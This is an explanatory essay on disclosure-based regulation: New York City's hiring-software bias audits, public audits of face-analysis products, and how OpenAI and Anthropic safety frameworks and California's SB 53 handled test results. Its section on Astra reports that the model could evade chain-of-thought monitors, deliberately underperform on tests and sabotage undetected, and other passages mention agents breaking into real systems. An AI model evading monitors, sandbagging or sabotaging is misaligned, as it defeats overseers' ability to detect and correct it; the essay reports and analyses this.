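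The employer knows how many of the 20 advanced, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report this number because it may narrow the range, though it doesn't always. If 10 of the 20 advanced, they could all be men and the 10 rejected applicants all women. The women's rate would then be 40/110 and the men's 60/110, for a ratio of 0.67 again. If the 10 who advanced were all women and the 10 rejected were all men, both rates would be 50/110 and the ratio would be 1.0.

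Missing data matter most for small groups. Suppose only five applicants are known to be Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander, and the software advances two of them. If the race of another 20 applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be as low as 0.08 (2/25) or as high as 0.88 (22/25). Readers could learn almost nothing from a published ratio about how the tool treats this group.

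### Choices that can hide a low ratio

An auditor can follow the city's rules exactly and still miss the bias that applicants experience, because the rules allow several convenient choices and require one poorly suited measure.

For tools that give applicants a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This measure is awkward because employers rarely have room for the top half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women receive scores, and 50 of each score above the median. The women's impact ratio, which is their rate divided by the men's, is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and those are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25 (4% of women divided by 16% of men), which the rules don't require the auditor to report.

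DCWP also lets employers that use the same tool rely on one audit of their pooled data, provided that each has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. They don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them advance 50 men and 50 women. The tenth, which has set a different cut-off score, advances 50 men and 20 women, so its own ratio is 0.4. In the pooled data, 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women advance, so all ten can post a ratio of 0.94.

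Gerchick and colleagues found signs that some employers' audits used shared data. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all about tools from the vendor HireVue, contained identical results for some groups. The rules allow employers to share data, so this doesn't necessarily mean anyone did anything wrong. But readers of these audits often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted them.

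When real data are too scarce for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from. About 16 percent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. In some, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the resulting ratios can't show how the tool treats real people. In others, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

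Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This is statistically sound, since a handful of applicants can produce extreme ratios, but it means that American Indian, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander applicants often have no published ratio. The required calculations also ignore age, disability and pregnancy, so an audit could miss a tool that rejected every applicant over 55.

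### What employers published

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students from a large class at Cornell University to act as job seekers. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched employers' websites and the employers' LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They recorded anything that looked like a bias audit or a notice about hiring software, and the researchers removed the false matches. The students did not submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

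Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than warehouse or restaurant work. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had found in a pilot study before drawing the final sample at random. This probably made posted audits look more common than they were.

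The students often failed to find a document even after clicking through 17 to 19 pages of a website. Employers put audits in page footers, FAQs and downloadable files, among privacy notices and diversity statements. None of the audits included enough explanation of the results to help someone decide whether to apply. The rules didn't require an explanation that a lower ratio means a greater disadvantage.

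Some employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so the 18 reports included only 13 different ones. These contained 386 impact ratios, nine of them below 0.8. Judging by these numbers, nearly all the hiring software in New York appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

The paper also gives 96 percent as the share of reports with ratios above 0.8, and Gerchick and colleagues repeat it as the share of ratios. Neither matches the counts. Nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.8, or 2.3 percent, which leaves almost 98 percent at or above it. The figure can't be a share of the 13 reports either, since 12 of 13 is 92 percent. The counts are safer to use.

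Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and in more places, checking the websites of employers, vendors and auditors for more than a year and following leads from one report to the next. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job in a given year as one audit. The reports came from 31 organisations, and the researchers found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue. More than 98 percent of those companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry report they cite, though much of it may fall outside the law.

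Their results look much worse, with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. When the researchers treated each breakdown of a tool's results as a separate set, the share with a low ratio fell to 23 percent. In 41 percent of the sets with low ratios, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a group of white applicants. The other sets with low ratios showed no clear pattern.

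Eighty-three percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Using the formula above, the researchers calculated that 70 percent of the impact ratios could actually be below 0.8. This is an extreme case because it assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to a single group, which is unlikely. If they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure would be 28 percent. The researchers doubted that assumption too, since people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it.

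In 54 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1.0, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. Those auditors had divided by another group's rate. Most of these audits came from DCI Consulting Group and covered HireVue tools, and the firm's way of combining the data sometimes produced this result. In the only other case, the auditor appeared to have excluded groups below 2 percent of the data when choosing the highest rate. Suppose a small group has a selection rate of 0.6, men 0.5 and women 0.4. Dividing by the men's rate gives women a ratio of 0.8, while dividing by the highest rate gives 0.67.

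The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The missing reports don't necessarily show violations, because an employer that stopped using the tool would not need another audit. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

### Why the two studies look so different

One study found that nine of 386 ratios were low, while the other found low ratios in 53 percent of audits. Both findings can be true because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits.

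| | Wright and colleagues | Gerchick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period of search | October and November 2023 | July 2023 to November 2024 |
| Where they looked | 391 employers, mainly ones that hire Cornell graduates | Employers, vendors and auditors |
| What they found | 18 reports, 13 of them different | 44 reports containing 116 audits |
| Unit they counted | Single impact ratios | Whole audits |
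| Low results | 9 of 386 ratios | 53 percent of audits had at least one |

The 13 different reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio independently had a 2.3 percent chance of being below 0.8, the chance that a report with 30 ratios had none below 0.8 would be 0.977^30, or about 0.5. About half of such reports would therefore contain at least one low ratio, even though about 98 percent of all the ratios were 0.8 or higher.

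This calculation shows only that the two numbers are compatible. Low ratios probably cluster in particular tools, and a typical audit in the later study may have had fewer than 30 ratios. The later study also adds a second year of audits and reports posted by vendors, so part of the gap may be real.

Neither number measures how many tools discriminate. A fair tool can produce a low ratio by luck, especially for a small group. Suppose a tool gives everyone a 50 percent chance of advancing, and exactly half of a large comparison group advances. In a group of ten, three or fewer will advance about 17 percent of the time, giving the group a ratio of 0.6 or lower. An audit with a dozen small groups could easily contain one such result. A discriminatory tool can also produce a ratio as high as 0.9 if the audit relies on pooled data, a median score or an incomplete set of applicants.

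The published numbers can mislead in another way if employers with bad results keep them private.

### The audits that employers kept private

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in a companion project to the Cornell study, interviewed people who work in the audit industry. Wright and colleagues report that, in these workers' experience, many, if not most, of the hiring tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. They also report that several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

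The second statement is stronger evidence than the first, because auditors know which clients commissioned an audit and can check whether they posted it. Their view of the whole market may be skewed, and they have a commercial interest in suggesting that hiring software needs more auditing. Still, the interviews and the published numbers are consistent with employers posting favourable results and withholding the rest. Only nine of 386 published ratios are low, so if many tools do have low ratios, the unpublished audits are probably worse than the published ones.

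In one case that fits this account, an employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas and took it down before the students began their search. Other researchers had saved a copy. The employer may have stopped using its tool in New York City, which would have been a good reason to remove the audit, or it may have been hiding the result. It did not reply when Wright's team asked.

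Employers have a legal reason to hide a bad audit. Local Law 144 requires them to calculate the same ratio an investigator would use in a disparate impact case and to publish it, where any rejected applicant's lawyer can read it. No federal agency has promised to go easier on employers that publish, and even a ratio above 0.8 doesn't guarantee that an employer would win in court. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients that breaking the law is less risky than obeying it.

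The size of the penalties doesn't fully explain such advice. An employer that hides its audit is mostly betting that the city won't notice. Using an unaudited tool every day for a year could leave an employer owing the city more than half a million dollars. The first federal settlement over bias in hiring software, which the tutoring company iTutorGroup reached in 2023, cost $365,000. That software automatically rejected all older applicants, which is a much simpler case than a low impact ratio. Other discrimination cases can cost far more, but the city's fines would still be a serious deterrent if employers expected to pay them.

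The theory of disclosure predicts that a company may avoid a test if it must publish the result. These New York employers apparently paid for the test, learned the result and then broke the rule that required them to publish it. At least their managers knew about the problem, and some may have fixed it quietly. If so, the law improved hiring at companies that don't appear in any count of compliance.

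### How the city enforced the law

The State Comptroller's December 2025 review covered the work of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) from July 2023 to June 2025, the law's first two years. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

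The 17 potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which also produced the HireVue audits with the identical results. The problems may involve fewer than 17 companies, since one audit can have several faults. The Comptroller called them potential because nobody had fully investigated them.

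All 32 companies had published audits, and DCWP had taken their names from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The agency therefore checked the paperwork only of employers that had come forward, and missed any that had hidden an audit or wrongly decided that they didn't need one.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find the others, and few people complained. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's telephone line for public services, about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

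A better telephone service would have solved only part of the problem. DCWP asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type and to explain the suspected violation. Applicants usually learn that an employer uses a tool from the notice that the law requires. If the employer sends no notice, they are unlikely to know that they have anything to complain about or what the tool is called.

Sources disagree about whether DCWP could investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the agency could act without a complaint but rarely did. It could, for example, have followed up federal discrimination cases that named a vendor or an employer. It also made little use of its formal workbook for investigations or the specialists available to it at the city's technology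 office.

In its reply, DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. The point about resources is fair, but DCWP's not seeing widespread violations is weak evidence that there are none, because an agency that waits for complaints and reads only posted audits would miss them under null compliance.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate. It declined to study why so few people complained, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller found. The main gap in enforcement therefore remains, since an employer that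 posts nothing still has little reason to expect an investigation.

The agency changed considerably in 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a strategy on artificial intelligence that emphasised enforcing existing laws. A November note from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the agency has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

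An agency with data analysts could do much that the old one did not, such as comparing job advertisements with vendors' customer lists to find employers that should have posted an audit. But it is unclear whether the city has fined anyone under Local Law 144 yet. Levine's other early priorities include pricing, subscriptions and worker protection, which the same staff must also handle.

### Whether discrimination fell

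Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination in hiring. The published audits don't include the information needed to tell, and more audits in the same form would not help much.

Researchers can't make the kind of comparison economists made for drinking water, because nobody in New York published impact ratios before the law took effect, and employers outside the law still don't. The data cover only the employers that chose to comply, and only from the date they complied.

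The group of employers that publish audits also changes from year to year, which can make results appear to improve when they haven't. Suppose ten employers post audits one year, seven with a lowest ratio of 0.9 and three with 0.6, for an average of 0.81. If the three with low ratios post nothing the next year, the average rises to 0.9, even though no tool has become fairer. This is a serious risk in the real data because only 13 of the 25 reports have a later report to compare with.

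Tracking one employer's audits over time is also difficult. In 86 percent of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer started using the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose it. In 62 percent, they could not identify the job. Without a version number, they also couldn't tell whether a higher ratio meant the vendor had improved its software or a different group of people had applied. Employers and auditors sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier result was lost unless somebody had saved it.

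The law requires audits of hiring software but not of human recruiters, so even reliable ratios wouldn't show whether a tool is fairer than recruiters are. If an employer drops a biased tool because of the law, that removes the tool's bias, but the recruiters who then read the résumés may be more or less fair than the tool was. An applicant who distrusts a ratio of 0.7 has no figure for recruiters to compare it with.

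Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change hiring by making employers pause, measure what their tools do, and discuss whether they need them. Some employers in New York stopped using such tools, which is some evidence for this view. The same internal effect may explain the improvement in drinking water. To find out whether the law had this effect in New York, researchers would need employers' own hiring records from before and after they commissioned an audit, including those of employers that never posted one.

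## What AI companies did after testing their own models

Researchers got a partial version of the before-and-after comparison that New York lacks. It covered face-analysis software, at a time when no law required anyone to test it.

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++), made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies the results that December and publicly named the companies two months later. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

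| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between groups, 2017 | Gap between groups, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named in the first audit) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos (not named) | Unknown | 6.6% | Unknown | 22.5 points |
| Amazon (not named) | Unknown | 8.7% | Unknown | 31.4 points |

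The gap is the difference between a product's error rates for the groups it handled worst and best. All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months. IBM took 66 days, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. Amazon's software misjudged 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women and made no mistakes with lighter-skinned men.

The study's main weakness is that it lacks 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can tell whether they were improving just as fast from a worse start. It also covers only five companies. A follow-up, *Saving Face* (2020), adds some support. By then Amazon had faced a public audit and updated its product, and its smallest gaps were in gender classification, the task that auditors had tested. Microsoft showed the same pattern. But this suggests that the companies fixed what the public had seen and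 did less about the rest.

IBM repeated the test on the new version of its software and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17 percent. IBM had counted only the answers that the software gave with more than 99 percent confidence.

This audit had advantages that tests of frontier models usually lack. Outsiders ran it, every company's product was tested on the same photographs, and anyone could rank the scores. Frontier developers usually choose their own tests. The audited companies also seem to have given up little to fix the problem. They credited more varied training data, and the changes made their products more accurate overall, which they wanted anyway. Safeguards on a frontier model tend to use computing power and annoy customers.

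### How a safety framework turns a result into a safeguard

In 2026, OpenAI had to use almost all of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the 50-person threshold in California's SB 53. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development.

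If the company with the grid result used this framework, it would first run automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a warning sign. The results would go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, which would decide whether the model had crossed a threshold. A model meets one definition of Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target "given only a high level desired goal". The model that shut down the replica grid overnight came close to meeting this definition, though the committee could argue about whether the grid was well defended or the attack was novel.

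If the committee found the model Critical, staff would write a second report on the safeguards, and the committee would judge whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its recommendation would then go to the company's leadership, which could reject it. A board committee oversees these decisions.

The framework does contain a response, but people inside OpenAI decide at each stage whether it applies. The 2025 version set detailed standards for the safeguards on a High model but none for a Critical one. OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified the missing standards.

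### Results that led to action

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had an early test of whether such promises work in May 2025, when the company was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model would give meaningful help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make a biological or similar weapon, but it could not rule this out. It therefore released Opus 4 with its next level of safeguards, including filters for dangerous questions and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

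SB 53 was not yet law, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until that August. Anthropic therefore seems to have acted on inconclusive evidence because its own policy required it to. The requirement was also manageable, since Anthropic had to build the filters and accept that they would block some legitimate questions, but could still release the model.

OpenAI gave up more in response to its tests of a model called Astra. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents running a hacking test, which did not involve Astra, accidentally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that new tests had changed its view of Astra. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work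 with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent.

Eleven days later, many of those workloads were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. The company also said securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays".

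In further tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer it was running on. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company said it now rated the model Critical, the first to reach that level. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

Only the stricter security for Astra and the pause of work that did not meet it clearly followed from the test. OpenAI attributed the wider slowdown, including the hold on the largest run, to both the test and the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) described as the first time it had paused any development over safety. By OpenAI's later account, that pause followed the break-in, so it was a response to harm that had already happened.

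Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is also debatable. Fortune reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached Critical, yet some training and testing of Astra continued. OpenAI can fairly answer that it had put the missing safeguards in place by the time it formally rated Astra Critical. But it wrote those safeguards in the same few weeks and judged for itself that they were good enough. Although OpenAI had promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test the model's abilities, the framework gave them no veto.

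OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. In April, Anthropic had similarly shared Claude Mythos Preview with selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its restrictions would block some legitimate security work.

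OpenAI publicised the result partly out of caution, but it also had a commercial reason. According to Fortune (2026), the company was seeking customers for defensive cybersecurity and regarded those sales as a critical source of revenue. A test showing that a model could help attackers may also give defenders a reason to buy it. This doesn't make the safeguards less real, but a company would have much less commercial reason to publicise a test showing that its model could help make biological weapons.

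Anthropic faced a similar problem that summer and responded differently. It had found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right about its own systems, but outsiders had no common standard for checking either company's decision.

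### Results that changed little, or came late

Astra's tests also produced a bad result that did not delay its release. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discloses that Astra was harder to monitor this way than the previous model. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

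The 2025 framework required the company's case for its safeguards to hold up even if a highly capable model could undermine them. OpenAI argued that Astra had evaded monitors mostly when told to, and that in other tests it broke security rules less often than its predecessor. In one set of trials, the older model tried to attack forbidden targets 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. That is a reasonable argument for releasing the model, but it relies on the model's good behaviour at the point where the monitors became weaker. OpenAI published the finding on release day, so readers who disagreed could not have objected before the release.

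Those readers at least got the results when the model was released, which did not always happen. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card in August. These delays show that a company could leave publication until after launch, when customers had already chosen the product, though they don't prove that any company skipped a test or hid a bad result.

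SB 53 now requires the report at release, but a prompt report can still leave room for dispute. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### How the promises changed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their frameworks, and the changes are easiest to judge from the wording.

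| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: training and release | 2025: "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | 2026: no commitment to pause on its own if safeguards are not ready |
| OpenAI: release | 2023: only models that score "medium" or below once safeguards are in place | 2025: High models too, if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
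| OpenAI: further development | 2023: only models that score "high" or below once safeguards are in place | 2025: halt at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI: careless rivals | 2023: no provision | 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" |
| OpenAI: outside checks | 2023: independent third parties will audit the evaluations | 2025: third parties evaluate a model if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
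| OpenAI: Critical hacking ability | 2023: can exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" | 2025: can exploit them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |

Anthropic made the largest change. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models until safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far.

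Anthropic's main reason was competition. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes its argument that if "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The argument has some force, since a pause by one company doesn't make a rival's model safer. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic could have foreseen competition just as well in 2023, when it made the promise.

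People disagree about how firm the old promise had been. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Critics say the policy still read as unconditional, and that many people, including some who went to work in the field, had understood it that way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave Anthropic credit for dropping the promise openly, which he thought was better than breaking it quietly before a release. He also concluded that the company would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable.

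In exchange, Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public roadmap for its safety work, which it describes as ways to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy is therefore closer to a measurement-only rule. The change also matters legally, because California can't enforce a promise that the company has removed.

OpenAI's changes are more mixed. Under the first version of its framework (OpenAI, 2023), staff were to run the same evaluations on a model with its safeguards in place, and the company could release it only if it then scored "medium" or lower, which was close to a pass mark. In 2025 the company replaced the score with a judgement about whether safeguards were sufficient. A judgement can include evidence that a score misses, such as how quickly staff catch a malicious user, but it is also much harder for an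 outsider to prove wrong.

OpenAI also changed some definitions. In 2023, a model was Critical if it enabled anyone to make a known biological weapon. The 2025 definition leaves this out, so OpenAI could rate the same model only High and continue developing it. For hacking, the 2025 wording is stricter because it makes it easier for a model to count as Critical. Almost no model could meet one of the two old tests, which required it to exploit flaws in all the world's software. OpenAI used the 2025 wording when it rated Astra.

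OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. The company said persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm and needed answers from society as a whole. That may well be the real reason, but OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the 2023 rule, a score one level higher would have blocked a release unless safeguards brought it back down.

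Fortune (2025) reported that the clause on rivals drew particular criticism. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to first confirm the facts, announce the change, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause stricter than the critics' short version suggests. Still, OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and if every developer adopted such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their safeguards. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra in August and September 2026.

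OpenAI also wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached Critical, the company was still rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, it rated Astra by the 2025 definitions. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had meanwhile reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. The 2023 framework had assigned that team the day-to-day work of testing models for catastrophic risks.

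In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements such as California's SB 53. It describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. If only the newer document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, a promise that appears only in the older one, such as the halt at Critical, may not be legally binding.

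The timing of these revisions fits two explanations. OpenAI rewrote its rules two months before it announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause about two months before it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The companies may have weakened promises that were about to become hard to keep. They may also have learned, as they came closer to having to apply them, that rules written in 2023 did not suit the models they had built. Both probably played a part, and the companies' published reasons don't show how much each mattered.

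### What the scored surveys measure

Individual cases can mislead, so several groups have scored many companies at once. They mostly score what companies disclose.

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House, including commitments to test models before release and protect their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into specific items and looked for public evidence that each company had done them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

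That zero means the researchers looked for public evidence of this protection at 11 companies and found none. A company might still have excellent security and say nothing about it, partly because the details could help a thief.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, including their training data, their tests and how people use their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. By then the researchers had changed many of the questions and added new companies, so the fall is partly the result of a harder test. The earlier rise is some evidence that scoring companies prompts them to publish more. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit information themselves, and many supplied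 facts they had not released before.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts reviews evidence on each company and awards letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep much more capable AI under control. These grades are better evidence of conduct than a count of disclosures, but they depend on the judgement of a small panel that relies largely on public documents and what companies choose to tell it.

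None of these scores would show how a company handled the grid result. Suppose one developer publishes the result in full, explains its tests well and releases the model unchanged. Another gets the same result, spends three months fixing the problem and publishes two vague sentences. The first developer would rightly score higher on a transparency index, but a government that used that score to decide which model was safer would pick the wrong one. The first developer's report would still be more useful to outside researchers, whose work might over time make both models safer.

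### What would have happened without publication

The Astra case doesn't show that publishing test results makes companies act on them. OpenAI reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced the result and the pause together the next day, before the public could react. It may have expected trouble if it published the result and carried on as before. It may equally have acted because of the framework, or because its managers had just seen from the Hugging Face break-in what such a model could do.

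By then the decision was also no longer purely voluntary. SB 53 had been in force since January, and the European Commission had gained its enforcement powers five days before the announcement. Claude Opus 4 is better evidence of what a company does when no law requires it to act, but it is only one case, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy it was following.

The known cases are also a skewed sample, because companies reported most of them themselves. A developer that quietly retrained a model after a bad test would not appear here, nor would one that read the result and did nothing. For face analysis, Amazon and Kairos served as an imperfect comparison group. For frontier models, one could compare large developers with those below SB 53's revenue threshold, which have lighter duties, but the two groups differ in too many other ways for the comparison to mean much. Dated internal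 records would be more useful, especially any showing what managers planned to do before they knew whether the result would become public.

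## The first cases under California's law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and two disputes have arisen under it since, both involving OpenAI. In February, critics accused the company of breaking its own safety framework, which the law requires it to follow. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and a state official concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report it.

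### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. As Nolan reports, the framework requires safeguards to keep a model with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

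OpenAI replied that it did not need the extra safeguards. It had written in the model's system card that they are necessary only if a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work on its own for a long time. The two readings of the framework differ only for models that have High cyber ability but lack long-range autonomy.

| What the model can do | Safeguards needed, on the Midas Project's reading | Safeguards needed, on OpenAI's reading |
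|---|---|---|
| High hacking ability and long-range autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| High hacking ability without long-range autonomy | Yes | No |

OpenAI says that GPT-5.3-Codex lacks long-range autonomy. If that is true, the case depends on which reading of the framework is correct. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

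OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But OpenAI could have written that condition clearly into the framework before the release. Instead, it used the system card to explain what its promise meant, when the promise had become inconvenient.

The Midas Project also doubts that the model lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI has no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on proxy tests, which measure something related, and on the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If GPT-5.3-Codex does have long-range autonomy, it needed the safeguards on either reading.

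### What enforcing a company's own plan involves

To penalise OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general would first have to establish what the company had promised. Courts often read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it in contract disputes, but they tend to resolve doubts in the defendant's favour when the state seeks a penalty. SB 53 does not specify which approach applies to a safety framework.

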